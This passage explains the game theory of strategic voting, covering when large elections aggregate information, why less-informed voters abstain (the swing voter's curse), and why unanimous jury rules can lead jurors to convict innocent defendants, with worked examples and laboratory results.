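In equilibrium, voters with low costs always support the reform, voters with high costs always oppose it, and those between two cutoffs follow their signals. Because of this middle group, support is above one half when the benefit is above 50 and below one half when it is lower. A tie therefore suggests that the benefit is close to 50, and in a large electorate this evidence is so strong that a voter's own signal hardly matters. A voter with a cost of 30 should support the reform even after a discouraging signal, and a voter with a cost of 70 should oppose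 it even after an encouraging one. As the electorate grows, the cutoffs move closer together, and only voters with costs very close to 50 follow their signals.

As a result, about half of the electorate votes for the reform even if the benefit is 80. If the reform needed 60 percent of the vote, voters would behave as if the benefit were close to 60, and about 60 percent would support it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that a candidate's vote share is almost always very close to the share the rule requires. A narrow result is therefore poor evidence that an informed public would be evenly divided.

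The election can still reach the right result because the number of voters who use their signals keeps growing even as their share shrinks. The other voters choose based only on their costs, and their votes nearly cancel, leaving a random lead for one side that grows with the square root of the electorate. As an invented example, suppose 1 percent of a million voters follow their signals and split 60 to 40 in the right direction. They contribute a lead of 2,000 votes, while the random lead has a standard deviation of about 1,000. If the share falls to 0.1 percent in an electorate of a billion, their lead is 200,000 votes against a standard deviation of about 32,000. A shrinking share of voters can therefore decide an election more and more reliably if their number grows faster than the square root of the electorate.

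Schoenebeck and Tao object that voters would have to find the two cutoffs by solving equations with a complicated integral, and know that everyone else was doing the same. Voters must also know how preferences are distributed, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed that full information equivalence generally fails when they don't. If nobody knows whether the electorate's costs are mostly high or mostly low, a tie could result from a good reform and high costs or from a poor reform and low costs. More voters then use their signals, but the vote count reflects both the reform's quality and the voters' costs, so the wrong side can win.

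### News that moves voters in opposite directions

In the reform example, good news makes the reform more attractive to everyone. Bhattacharya (2013), in *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections*, studied elections where the same news attracts some voters and repels others. He proved that any voting rule aggregates information if, whenever beliefs about the state change, a randomly chosen voter is always more likely to switch towards one option than away from it. When preferences violate this condition, some equilibria are very likely to produce the wrong result under many voting rules.

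Bhattacharya (2023), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections*, uses a referendum on free trade to explain how this can happen. Suppose 60 percent of voters work in industry and 40 percent in farming. Free trade will help one sector and harm the other, but nobody knows which. If voters knew which sector would gain, they would pass the reform when it helped industry and reject it when it helped farming.

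In one bad equilibrium, the two sectors vote as blocs. Everyone in industry votes against the reform and almost every farmer votes for it, so it fails in both states. A few farmers still follow their signals, which makes support slightly higher when trade helps farming, say 40 percent instead of 39.9 percent. A tie is extremely unlikely in either state, but it is more likely when trade helps farming. Each voter therefore acts as if the reform will help farmers, so the two sectors keep voting as blocs.

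In another bad equilibrium, most people in both sectors vote for the status quo. Only those with the most to gain or lose follow their signals, and they respond to the same news in opposite ways, so their votes largely offset one another. The reform's few supporters come from both extremes.

In another equilibrium, moderate industrial workers follow their signals and decide the result correctly. Voters' expectations about one another determine which equilibrium occurs. If voters know which sector the reform would help and are unsure only about the size of its effects, all undecided voters respond to news in the same way, and every equilibrium gives the right result.

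Bhattacharya suggests this may help explain why referendums so often keep the status quo. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, only 8 of 44 proposed constitutional amendments had passed when he wrote. This is weak evidence for his explanation, because well-informed voters might also have rejected most of the 36 that failed.

### Evidence that votes cannot combine

In some elections, no combination of strategies can aggregate the voters' information, even if they all want the same thing. *Full Information Equivalence in Large Elections* (Barelli, Bhattacharya and Siga, 2022) shows when this happens.

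Suppose everyone wants to elect a candidate if he is a moderate and reject him if he is an extremist of either kind. Each voter's signal indicates only whether the candidate leans left or right. About half of the signals are "right" if he is a moderate, but the share might be 10 percent if he is a left-wing extremist or 90 percent if he is a right-wing one.

Let voters support him with probability $x$ after a "left" signal and $y$ after a "right" signal. If a share $\mu$ of the signals say "right", his expected vote share is

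$$(1-\mu)x + \mu y$$

This is a straight line in $\mu$, so his vote share as a moderate is halfway between his shares as a left extremist and as a right extremist. If he would lose in both extreme cases, he also loses as a moderate. Asymmetric strategies do not help, because averaging them gives another straight line.

The voters' incentives do not cause this failure, since the election would still go wrong in some states even if all the voters could commit to any strategy they liked. If they shared their signals before voting, they could count them and easily recognise a moderate, so talking can be essential even among people with the same goal.

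Barelli and colleagues give a geometric condition for information aggregation with two options. Each state is represented by a point showing how often each signal occurs in that state. Aggregation is possible if a straight line, or a plane or its equivalent in higher dimensions, separates the states where one option is better from those where the other is. By McLennan's argument, it is then also possible in equilibrium when voters have common interests. With only two states, one for each option, a separating line always exists if the signals are informative at all, so the problem does not arise in the simplest models.

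Aggregation is possible in all but exceptional cases if there are at least as many possible signals as states. In the example, it would be possible if some voters received a third signal that was especially common when the candidate was a moderate. Changing the voting rule helps much less. Barelli and colleagues proved that if approval voting, in which people may vote for several candidates, can aggregate information in a large electorate, then ordinary plurality voting can too.

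### Electorates whose size depends on the state

Turnout can also mislead voters. In *Information aggregation in Poisson elections*, Ekmekci and Lauermann (2022) considered elections in which the expected number of voters depends on the state. Turnout might vary with economic prospects or news coverage, or because an interested party makes it easier or harder to vote.

Suppose 1,000 people are likely to vote if A is right (state A) and 500 if B is right (state B). Only people with very strong signals for A vote for A, and they make up 10 percent of voters in state A and 5 percent in state B. B then leads by 800 votes in state A and by 450 in state B. B's lead is a larger share of the vote in state B, but it is smaller in number of votes, and a tie, though unlikely in both states, is much more likely in state B. Voters who consider the cases where their votes matter will therefore lean towards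 B, even if their own signals moderately favour A.

Ekmekci and Lauermann call this a "participation curse". They proved that whenever expected turnout differs between the states, a large election has an equilibrium in which the option suited to the low-turnout state almost always wins. This equilibrium is *responsive*, meaning that votes depend on signals at least some of the time, and allowing people to abstain does not remove it. The same election also has an equilibrium that gives the right result, as the economist Roger Myerson showed in 1998. If expected turnout is the same in both states and the strongest signals on each side can outweigh the prior, every equilibrium gives the right result in a large enough electorate.

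When turnout depends on the state of the world, turnout is itself evidence, so the electorate has more information than one of constant size. It can still do worse, because voters do not see the turnout before they vote and have to guess when a tie is most likely.

### Asking voters to predict the vote

When signals are systematically biased towards one option, an organiser can ask voters for information beyond their votes. If 90 percent of voters see an A signal in state A and 60 percent see one in state B, most signals favour A in both states. The organiser could identify the state by comparing the actual share of A signals with these two figures, but may not know them.

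Voters' predictions about each other's signals can help identify the true state. If two states are equally likely, and 90 percent of voters receive A signals in state A but only 60 percent do in state B, a voter with an A signal gives state A a probability of 0.6 and expects 78 percent of voters to have A signals. A voter with a B signal gives state A a probability of 0.2 and expects 66 percent. Both predictions are too low in state A and too high in state B. The psychologist Dražen Prelec and his colleagues therefore proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more common than people predicted. Their method assumes that people report honestly.

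Schoenebeck and Tao adapted it for voters who care about the result. Each voter says whether she wants A regardless of the state, B regardless of the state, or whichever option suits the state. Voters in the last group also say whether their evidence has moved them towards A or B, and predict what share of all reports will be for A. The organiser records each committed supporter of A as reporting A and predicting 0 percent, and each committed supporter of B as reporting B and predicting 100 percent. If committed supporters of one option form a majority, that option wins. Otherwise, A wins if its share of reports is higher than the median prediction.

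Suppose a fifth of the voters always want A, a fifth always want B, and the rest want the option that suits the state. Voters in this last group now predict that 66.8 percent of reports will be for A if they got an A signal, and 59.6 percent if they got a B signal. In a large electorate, the median of all predictions is 66.8 percent in both states. A wins in state A because its share of reports, 74 percent, is above that median, and loses in state B, where its share is 56 percent.

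Committed supporters of A want to raise the share of reports for A and lower the median prediction, but the rule already counts them in the way that most favours A on both measures. Voters who want the option that suits the state almost always get it, so they have little reason to lie. A coalition of committed supporters from both sides would not work, because any change that benefits one side hurts the other. Schoenebeck and Tao proved that the most any group can gain by misreporting together shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows.

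Schoenebeck and Tao showed that a voting method can both remove groups' incentive to lie and reliably find the option a majority would want only if voters know roughly how many people are committed to each side. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* raises the more practical objection that the public may not trust such a complicated procedure, and recommends holding an ordinary poll before the vote instead.

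## Abstention by less-informed voters

Most of the voters discussed so far had to choose a side, but real voters can also abstain, and many do so after reaching the polling station. In *The Swing Voter's Curse*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995) start from the 1994 Illinois elections, where 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a state constitutional amendment. The effort of getting to the polls cannot explain the gap, and neither can fatigue, because the amendment came first on the ballot. They argue that a voter who knows less than others may do better to abstain and let them decide, even if voting is free and she has an opinion.

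### The swing voter's curse

Two people vote on A or B, and a coin toss settles a tie. Both want A in one state of the world and B in the other, and the two states are equally likely. One voter knows the state and the other knows nothing about it. If the uninformed voter abstains, the informed voter decides alone and the result is always right. If the uninformed voter votes, she picks the wrong option half the time, which produces a tie, and the coin then gives the wrong result half the time. The result is right only three times in four.

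The less-informed voter can change the result only by cancelling the informed voter's vote, so her vote can only do harm. Feddersen and Pesendorfer named this problem the *swing voter's curse*. It remains even if she has an opinion. If she thought A was right with probability 0.9 and voted for A, the result would be right 95 percent of the time, which is still less often than if she abstained.

Suppose there is also a partisan who votes for A in both states. If the uninformed voter abstains, A wins 2-0 in state A, but the vote is tied in state B, so the result is again right three times in four. If she votes for B, A wins 2-1 in state A and B wins 2-1 in state B. The result is always right because her vote cancels the partisan's and leaves the decision to the informed voter. She should vote for B even if she thinks A is right with probability 0.9, since her vote matters only when the informed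 voter has also chosen B.

### Partisans and independents in a large electorate

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's general model has partisans on both sides and independents who want the option that suits the state. Some independents know the state, and the rest know only its prior probability. Nobody knows exactly how many voters of each kind there are. Partisans always vote for their own side and informed independents always vote for the right one, so only the uninformed independents have a real choice.

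Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that an uninformed independent who is indifferent between voting for A and voting for B strictly prefers to abstain. The informed independents all vote for the right side, so the wrong side is more likely than the right side to be one vote short of a tie. Her vote would therefore be more likely to save the wrong side from defeat than to save the right side.

If A has more partisans than B, the uninformed independents also have to make up the difference. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of the electorate who are partisans of A and B, and let $u$ be the share who are uninformed independents. If $u$ is larger than $a-b$, then in a large electorate each uninformed independent votes for B with a probability close to

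$$\frac{a-b}{u}$$

and otherwise abstains. If they voted for B less often than this, a tie would be much more likely in state B, where the informed votes help to close the gap, and each of them would want to vote for B. If they voted for B more often, a tie would point to state A and each would want to vote for A. When $u$ is too small to close the gap, they all vote for B. When the two groups of partisans are equal, nearly all of them abstain.

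The prior does not appear in the formula because, in a large electorate, even a small departure from the right amount of compensation makes a tie strong enough evidence about the state to outweigh the prior.

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's numerical example, 36 percent of the electorate are partisans of one candidate, 28 percent are partisans of the other, and 36 percent are independents, of whom one in ten is informed. About a quarter of the uninformed independents vote for the candidate with fewer partisans, which offsets the other candidate's partisan advantage. The rest, 24 percent of the electorate, abstain. The informed independents, less than 4 percent of the electorate, then decide the result by a margin of about 5 percent of the votes cast.

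Large elections in this model also have full information equivalence. If the uninformed independents had all voted for the candidate favoured by the prior instead, that candidate could have won in both states.

If one independent in five were informed in the example, abstention would fall from 24 to 21 percent, even though the winning margin would rise to about 9 percent and each vote would be less likely to be decisive. Theories based on the cost of voting usually predict that abstention rises when votes are less likely to be decisive.

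### Degrees of expertise

Voters' knowledge usually varies by degree rather than being all or nothing. In *Aggregating Information by Voting*, McMurray (2013) gave each voter a signal with a precision between one half and 1, which could differ from voter to voter. Voters know their own precision and how precision is distributed across the electorate, and they all want the right result. In equilibrium, voters whose precision is above some threshold vote as their signals indicate, and the rest abstain.

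In a very large electorate, the precision threshold for voting stays well below 1, even though all but the greatest experts could rely on thousands of better-informed people. If precision is spread evenly between one half and 1, the threshold settles at about 0.71, and 59 percent of the electorate votes. Since the average precision is 0.75, some people with below-average expertise still vote.

The people who do vote have an average precision of about 0.85, so the right side receives 5.8 times as many votes as the wrong side. In a large election, a vote for the wrong side is then 2.4 times (the square root of 5.8) as likely to be pivotal as a vote for the right side. A voter should therefore take part if her odds of being right are better than 2.4 to 1, meaning a precision above 0.71. The factor does not keep rising as the electorate grows, because the right side's expected lead increases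 but so does the random variation in the vote, and a difference of one or two votes in a close result becomes less informative.

Turnout is similar when information is much better or much worse. If a fifth of the electorate were infallible and the rest had precision spread evenly as before, half of the fallible citizens would still vote, for a total turnout of 60 percent. In another of McMurray's examples, nobody has a precision above 0.51, and 56 percent vote. But turnout reaches 100 percent when everyone is equally well informed, as in Condorcet's theorem. In these models, people don't choose how much they know, although some may choose to remain ignorant if information costs money.

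When less-informed voters abstain, the evidence in their signals is lost. An ideal procedure would count every signal and give more weight to the precise ones, but ordinary ballots count equally. By abstaining, people with weak signals shift influence to those with stronger ones.

Suppose an expert is right with probability 0.9 and each of her six colleagues is right with probability 0.6. If all seven vote, the majority is right with probability 0.79, so the colleagues should abstain and let the expert decide, which raises the group's accuracy to 0.9. Abstaining discards some useful evidence, because if all six disagreed with the expert, they would more likely be right than she would. But this would happen so rarely that overruling her in those cases would raise the group's accuracy only from 0.900 to 0.901.

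McMurray used McLennan's argument for voters with a common goal to prove that the best possible pattern of voting and abstaining is always an equilibrium. Making everyone vote would therefore reduce accuracy, and so would discouraging the moderately informed people who vote in that equilibrium. In very large electorates, either policy makes little difference because the right side almost always wins. Low turnout is also weak evidence of a bad decision. When voters become better informed, the least expert among them have more reason to abstain, so turnout falls as accuracy improves.

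### Compulsory voting

Abstention can help even when everyone's information is equally good. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan compared voluntary and compulsory voting when evidence for one option is stronger than evidence for the other. As McMurray explains, people with the weaker kind of signal must reduce its influence. They sometimes do this by abstaining if they are allowed to, but under compulsory voting they sometimes vote against their own signals, which wastes more information.

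As in the earlier example with three voters, suppose voters see an A signal with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.4 in state B, so a B signal is much stronger evidence. If voting is compulsory in a large electorate, people with A signals vote for B about 23 percent of the time, and the correct side gets about 69 percent of the vote in either state. If voting is voluntary, everyone with a B signal votes for B, while people with A signals vote for A a little less than half the time and otherwise abstain. In a group of 100, the correct side's expected lead is then about 5 standard deviations, compared with about 4 under compulsory voting. Krishna and Morgan found that compulsory voting is also less efficient when going to the polls is costly, even though very few people then vote if they are free to abstain.

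### A laboratory test

Surveys show that better-informed people vote more often, but that would also be true if people disliked voting on matters they knew little about. A stronger test is whether uninformed people vote against the option they think more likely in order to offset partisans. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2007), in *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections*, tested this with students at New York University.

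Each group had 17 or 21 independents, all of whom earned more if the group chose correctly. In every election, each independent had a one-in-four chance of learning the state and otherwise learned nothing. The experimenters added 0, 6 or 12 partisan votes for A. The probability of state A was 1/2 in two sessions and 5/9 in the other two. Each session included ten elections with each number of partisans, starting with 12 partisans in two sessions and with none in the other two. The four sessions produced 120 elections and 2,400 individual decisions.

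Informed students voted for the right option 99 percent of the time. The table shows what the uninformed students did, in percent. In theory, each of them should either vote for B or abstain.

| Probability of A | Independents | Partisans for A | Voted B | Predicted B | Abstained | Voted A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 17 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 87 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 17 | 6 | 55 | 42 | 41 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 17 | 12 | 76 | 86 | 13 | 10 |
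| 1/2 | 21 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 83 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 21 | 6 | 42 | 33 | 38 | 20 |
| 1/2 | 21 | 12 | 48 | 69 | 31 | 21 |
| 5/9 | 21 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 88 | 10 |
| 5/9 | 21 | 6 | 35 | 32 | 54 | 11 |
| 5/9 | 21 | 12 | 62 | 69 | 21 | 18 |

Without partisans, more than 80 percent of uninformed students abstained. When the number of partisans rose, many voted for B instead, even in sessions where the prior favored A. If they had simply followed the prior, they would have voted for A in those sessions regardless of the number of partisans, but no more than 18 percent did.

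In *Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2008) corrected errors in the results they had first published. In the corrected results, the groups always chose A when it was right. When B was right, they chose it 97 percent of the time with no partisans, 89 percent with 6 and only 53 percent with 12, where the theory predicted 98 percent.

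Fairly small individual errors can explain most of that shortfall. With 21 independents, 12 partisans and a probability of 5/9 for state A, about 5 voters would know that B was right and 16 would not. If 62 percent of the 16 voted for B and 18 percent for A, each side would have about 15 votes, including the 12 partisans for A. At the predicted rate, B would lead by about 16 to 12. Even so, the students' compensation helped a lot, because five informed votes alone could not have beaten 12 partisans.

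*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009), by the same researchers, found similar behaviour in groups with seven independents, where the accuracy of decisions, turnout and winning margins all came close to the predictions. In most conditions, uninformed students voted for A somewhat more often in the larger groups, so it is unclear how well the results would hold in a real electorate. The students also knew the number of partisans and could be sure that informed voters made no mistakes. McMurray cites an experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa in which people failed to reason strategically even in a very simple election. He suggests that voters might reach the same behaviour without thinking about ties, by asking how well informed someone should be to vote and then applying that standard to themselves.

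### When the margin matters

The swing voter's curse depends on the rare cases in which one vote decides who wins. But a party that wins by a wide margin may be able to change policy more than one that barely wins. *The Marginal Voter's Curse* (Herrera, Llorente-Saguer and McMurray, 2014) studies elections where every vote moves policy slightly towards the party it supports.

Suppose the better party has three of five votes, or 60 percent. A sixth vote for it would raise its share by 7 percentage points, to 67 percent, while one for its opponent would lower its share by 10 points, to 50 percent. The better party is usually ahead, so an uninformed vote does more harm when it is wrong than good when it is right. Uninformed people should therefore abstain even if they have no chance of deciding who wins.

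This *marginal voter's curse* causes more abstention than the swing voter's curse does. If policy depends only on vote shares and there are no partisans, anyone less accurate than the average voter lowers the better party's expected share by voting, and so should abstain. When these people abstain, the average accuracy of the remaining voters rises, and others fall below it. In a very large electorate, only a tiny fraction of people, who are nearly infallible, still vote.

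Partisans stop this process by keeping the better party's share down. If half the electorate are partisans, split equally between the parties, and the independents' precision is uniformly distributed between one half and 1, Herrera and colleagues' equations imply that 73 percent of independents vote. The figure would be 87 percent if all that mattered was which party won.

Real policy probably depends on both the winner and the margin. Herrera and colleagues proved that in large elections, any direct effect of the margin on policy makes people behave as if only the margin mattered, because the chance of a tie shrinks much faster than one vote's effect on the vote share. Equal numbers of partisans on each side, which cancel out when only the winner matters, then pull vote shares towards 50 percent and policy towards a compromise that no independent would choose if she knew the state of the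 world.

The curse disappears if a vote has the same effect no matter how many other people support the same party. This would happen if a party's influence depended on its lead as a share of the whole electorate, including those who abstained. Herrera and colleagues leave open which assumption fits real elections better. Uninformed people may have another reason to abstain if politicians learn from the vote. In McMurray (2017), *Voting as communicating*, the winning candidate uses the votes as evidence about which policy is best, and people with poor information abstain to avoid misleading the winner.

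### Delegating votes and polling first

Abstaining increases the influence of everyone who votes, well informed or not. Under *liquid democracy*, people can instead give their votes to someone they trust. In *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023) showed that the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best one without it, in groups of any size. This holds even if people cannot tell who is an expert and who is a partisan.

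A group has one expert with a precision of 0.8 and four colleagues, each with a precision of 0.65. Without delegation, the group does best if all five vote, and it is right with probability 0.811. If one colleague gives her vote to the expert, the expert has two votes and loses only if the other three colleagues all disagree with her. This raises the group's accuracy to 0.821, close to the 0.824 it could reach by sharing all its signals.

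But if all four colleagues delegate, the expert decides alone and the accuracy falls to 0.8. This is also an equilibrium, because no colleague can raise the accuracy by taking back only her own vote. The expert would still have four of the five. Dhillon and colleagues cite an experiment in which people delegated too much, and the German Pirate Party, where a few celebrities collected large numbers of votes. They found that coordination is much easier if at least one independent voter is well enough informed and everyone knows who is who.

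An opinion poll before the election can also remove the reason to abstain. Jo (2023), in *Informational roles of pre-election polls*, added a poll to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model and found an equilibrium in which everyone answers truthfully and then votes. Suppose 30 uninformed voters think A is probably better and 10 informed voters know which option is better. If the informed voters favour A, all 40 people name A in the poll. If they favour B, 30 people name A and 10 name B, and the uninformed voters can infer that B is better. They can then safely vote for B, and A loses the election despite leading in the poll.

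## Unanimous verdicts and the conviction of the innocent

A criminal jury in the United States can convict only if every juror votes to do so. Many legal theorists believe that this rule protects the innocent, because a single juror with doubts can prevent a conviction. If 12 jurors voted according to their own signals, and those signals were conditionally independent with precision 0.7, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant would be about 1 in 1.9 million. But Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that jurors who consider when their votes matter will often vote against their signals. The same jury may then convict a fifth of innocent defendants.

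### How unanimity changes a juror's vote

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each of $n$ jurors receives a signal of precision $p$ and votes once, without discussion. The jury convicts if all $n$ vote "guilty" and acquits otherwise. The jurors prefer conviction when the probability of guilt exceeds $q$, their shared *threshold of reasonable doubt*. At $q = 0.5$ they consider a wrongful conviction as bad as one wrongful acquittal, and at $q = 0.9$ as bad as nine.

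A juror's vote is pivotal only if all the others vote "guilty", since otherwise the defendant goes free whatever she does. Suppose she is one of 12 jurors, her signal is "innocent", and the others vote as their signals indicate. Her vote then matters only when there are 11 "guilty" signals against her one. At $p = 0.7$, a margin of ten signals makes the odds of guilt almost 4,800 to 1, so she should vote to convict.

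Every juror can reason this way, but if they all voted "guilty" whatever their signals, the other votes would contain no information. A juror with an "innocent" signal should then follow it. In the symmetric responsive equilibrium, jurors with "guilty" signals always vote "guilty", and jurors with "innocent" signals do so with some probability $\sigma$. (Everyone voting to acquit is also an equilibrium.)

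A juror votes "guilty" with probability $\gamma_G = p + (1-p)\sigma$ if the defendant is guilty and $\gamma_I = (1-p) + p\sigma$ if he is innocent. A juror with an "innocent" signal will randomise only if she is indifferent between her two votes. When her vote is pivotal, the odds of guilt must therefore exactly equal the odds at her threshold:

$$\left(\frac{\gamma_G}{\gamma_I}\right)^{n-1}\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

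The first factor is the evidence from the other $n-1$ "guilty" votes, and the second is the evidence from her own signal. Writing $f = (1-q)(1-p)/(qp)$, the condition becomes $\gamma_I/\gamma_G = f^{1/(n-1)}$, which gives

$$\sigma = \frac{p\,f^{1/(n-1)} - (1-p)}{p - (1-p)\,f^{1/(n-1)}}$$

The jury convicts an innocent defendant with probability $\gamma_I^n$ and acquits a guilty one with probability $1-\gamma_G^n$. For $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.5$, the results are as follows:

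| Jurors | "Guilty" votes after an "innocent" signal | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted | Innocent convicted if all follow their signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 14% | 50% | 2.7% |
| 6 | 65% | 19% | 48% | 0.07% |
| 12 | 82% | 21% | 48% | below 0.0001% |
| Limit | 100% | 23% | 47% | 0% |

As the jury grows, jurors become more willing to vote against an "innocent" signal, because agreement among a larger number of others would be stronger evidence if their votes were equally informative. The expected number of votes to acquit therefore levels off. In the example it approaches 1.48 if the defendant is innocent and 0.64 if he is guilty. The jury convicts only when there are no such votes at all, which happens with a probability of about 23 percent in the first case and 53 percent in the second. In general, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant approaches

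$$f^{\,p/(2p-1)}$$

and the probability of acquitting a guilty one approaches

$$1 - f^{\,(1-p)/(2p-1)}$$

The likelihood ratio of a conviction, which is the probability of convicting a guilty defendant divided by the probability of convicting an innocent one, approaches $1/f$ as the jury grows. In the example this limit is 7/3, the same as the ratio for one "guilty" signal, so a unanimous conviction by a thousand jurors is barely stronger evidence of guilt than one juror's signal.

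Averaged over guilty and innocent defendants, a very large jury is wrong 35 percent of the time, while a single juror would be wrong 30 percent of the time. The jury could match the single juror if one member followed her signal and the rest always voted "guilty". This is also an equilibrium at $q = 0.5$, but the jurors would have to agree on which of them follows her signal, as in the earlier example with three voters.

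### How many votes should a conviction need?

Feddersen and Pesendorfer also compared voting rules for a jury of 12, with more accurate signals ($p = 0.8$) and a stricter threshold ($q = 0.9$). The same equilibrium calculation for each rule from 7 votes to 12 gives these error rates:

| Votes needed to convict | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.39% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 0.11% | 7% |
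| 9 | 0.25% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.45% | 25% |
| 11 | 0.67% | 41% |
| 12 | 0.69% | 65% |

Unanimity is worse than a 7-vote rule on both counts. When 7 votes are enough to convict, informative voting is an equilibrium. A pivotal juror knows that the others split 6 to 5 for conviction. If her own signal is "guilty", the signals favor guilt 7 to 5, and the odds of guilt are 16 to 1, above the 9 to 1 she requires to convict. If her signal is "innocent", the signals are tied 6 to 6, and she should vote to acquit.

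A moderate supermajority rule can still protect the innocent, since the rate of wrongful convictions is lowest when 8 votes are needed to convict. When more votes are required, jurors with "innocent" signals vote "guilty" so much more often that the rate rises again.

Under the unanimity rule, strategic voting helps these jurors. If they all followed their signals, they would almost never convict an innocent defendant, but they would acquit 93 percent of the guilty. When they vote strategically, they acquit 65 percent of the guilty and convict 0.69 percent of the innocent. They prefer this outcome even though they consider a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

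As the jury grows, the probabilities of both errors approach zero under any rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes short of unanimity. Suppose conviction requires two thirds of the votes, with $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.5$ as before. In a very large jury, jurors with "innocent" signals vote "guilty" about 31 percent of the time. The expected share of "guilty" votes is then 52 percent for an innocent defendant and 79 percent for a guilty one. The required 67 percent lies between these, so the verdict is almost certain to be right.

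The jurors' incentives keep the two shares on opposite sides of the requirement. If both were above 67 percent, a result close to the requirement would be strong evidence of innocence, and jurors would become less willing to convict. They would become more willing if both were below it, because a close result would then be strong evidence of guilt. Under unanimity the requirement is 100 percent, which no share can exceed, so both shares approach 100 percent. The difference between them shrinks too quickly for a larger jury to separate the guilty from the innocent.

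### Hung juries and American law

The 1998 model treats any disagreement as an acquittal, but American courts rarely do. *Nonunanimous Acquittals* (Povilonis, 2026) describes the current law. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a unanimous jury to convict. The Constitution does not require unanimity to acquit, but the federal courts and 49 states do. In those courts, a divided jury (a "hung jury") leads to a mistrial, and the prosecutor may try the defendant again. Only Oregon accepts acquittals by 11 votes to 1 or 10 to 2. Until 2020, it also allowed convictions by 10 to 2.

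*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 1997, published as an article in 2000) adds mistrials to the model. A juror's vote then matters in two cases. If everyone else votes to convict, she chooses between a conviction and a mistrial, and if everyone else votes to acquit, she chooses between an acquittal and a mistrial. The second case gives a juror with an "innocent" signal a reason to follow it.

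Suppose again that 12 jurors have signals of precision 0.7, and that 11 of them follow their signals. If the twelfth has an "innocent" signal, the others are 7/3 times as likely to agree on acquittal as on conviction. By voting "guilty" she would turn an acquittal into a mistrial if the others all vote to acquit, and a mistrial into a conviction if they all vote to convict. The others are almost certainly right in both cases, so she should vote to acquit if a mistrial is equally undesirable whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. By the same reasoning, a juror with a "guilty" signal should vote to convict. In a large jury, jurors should still follow their signals unless a mistrial is more than 7/3 times as bad for one kind of defendant as for the other.

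Coughlan found general conditions under which jurors vote this way in equilibrium. He also proved that, under these conditions, unanimity leads to fewer mistaken verdicts and serves the jurors' goals better than any other voting rule. In the example, when the jury reaches a verdict, it is wrong about once in 26,000 times.

If each of 12 jurors voted on an independent signal of precision 0.7, the jury would hang in 98.6 percent of trials, and it would take about 72 trials on average to get a unanimous verdict. The largest study that Povilonis cites found that juries hung in about 6.2 percent of state felony trials from 1980 to 1997, and in 1 to 2 percent of federal trials. To match the state figure with independent votes, each juror would need a precision of about 0.995. It is much more likely that jurors agree so often because they have seen the same evidence and talked it over. Coughlan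 showed that a straw poll before the vote can also make honest voting an equilibrium.

His argument about mistrials depends on requiring unanimity for both verdicts. Suppose the same 12 jurors vote under Oregon's present rule, and a juror has a "guilty" signal while the others vote according to their own signals. The others are more than four times as likely to split 9–2 for acquittal as to cast 11 votes for conviction. If they split 9–2, her "guilty" vote would turn an acquittal that is 99 percent likely to be right into a mistrial. If a mistrial is equally bad whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, she should therefore vote to acquit, so jurors again have a reason to vote against their evidence, this time in the defendant's favour.

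Povilonis supports Oregon's approach for a different reason. The prosecution has the burden of proof, but in most states it can prevent an acquittal and get another chance by persuading just one juror. Prosecutors continue with almost 80 percent of cases after a hung jury.

### Stronger evidence and uncertain jurors

A signal with only two values crudely describes what a juror learns at a trial. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, allowed evidence to vary continuously in strength. Each juror then votes "guilty" if the evidence against the defendant looks stronger to her than some cutoff, so jurors no longer need to randomise as they did in the earlier model.

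In one of Duggan and Martinelli's examples, the strength of incriminating evidence has an exponential distribution, so weak evidence is more common than strong evidence for both guilty and innocent defendants. Suppose the strength averages 1 for guilty defendants and 0.5 for innocent ones, and the jurors consider both errors equally bad. A juror deciding alone would convict if her evidence were stronger than 0.69. If conviction requires a unanimous vote of $n$ jurors, the cutoff falls to $0.69/n$, so each juror on a jury of 12 votes to convict if her evidence is stronger than 0.058. Under this rule, a jury of any size convicts 25 percent of innocent defendants and acquits 50 percent of guilty ones.

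Duggan and Martinelli proved that the probabilities of convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one both approach zero as the jury grows, under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes short of unanimity. They also gave a condition under which a convicted defendant is more likely to be innocent under unanimity than under any other rule. The exponential example satisfies this condition, and so does the two-signal model when conviction requires a clear majority. But in a 1999 revision, they gave an example in which this bias is reversed, and showed that a large jury can sometimes avoid mistakes under unanimity.

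What matters is whether some evidence can point to innocence almost conclusively. As an invented example, score each juror's impression from 0 to 1. If the defendant is innocent, every score is equally likely. If he is guilty, the probability of a score is proportional to the score itself, so a score near 0 almost proves innocence. With equally bad errors, the equilibrium results under unanimity are now much better:

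| Jurors | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19% | 19% |
| 100 | 5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |

A juror with a score very close to 0 will vote to acquit even if everyone else votes to convict. A larger jury is more likely to include someone who receives such a score when the defendant is innocent. In the two-signal model, no juror can have evidence that strong. Unanimity therefore makes most sense where a single juror might notice something that clears the defendant, such as a flaw in the timeline that everyone else has missed. Even in the example with scores, however, a jury of 12 convicts almost a fifth of innocent defendants.

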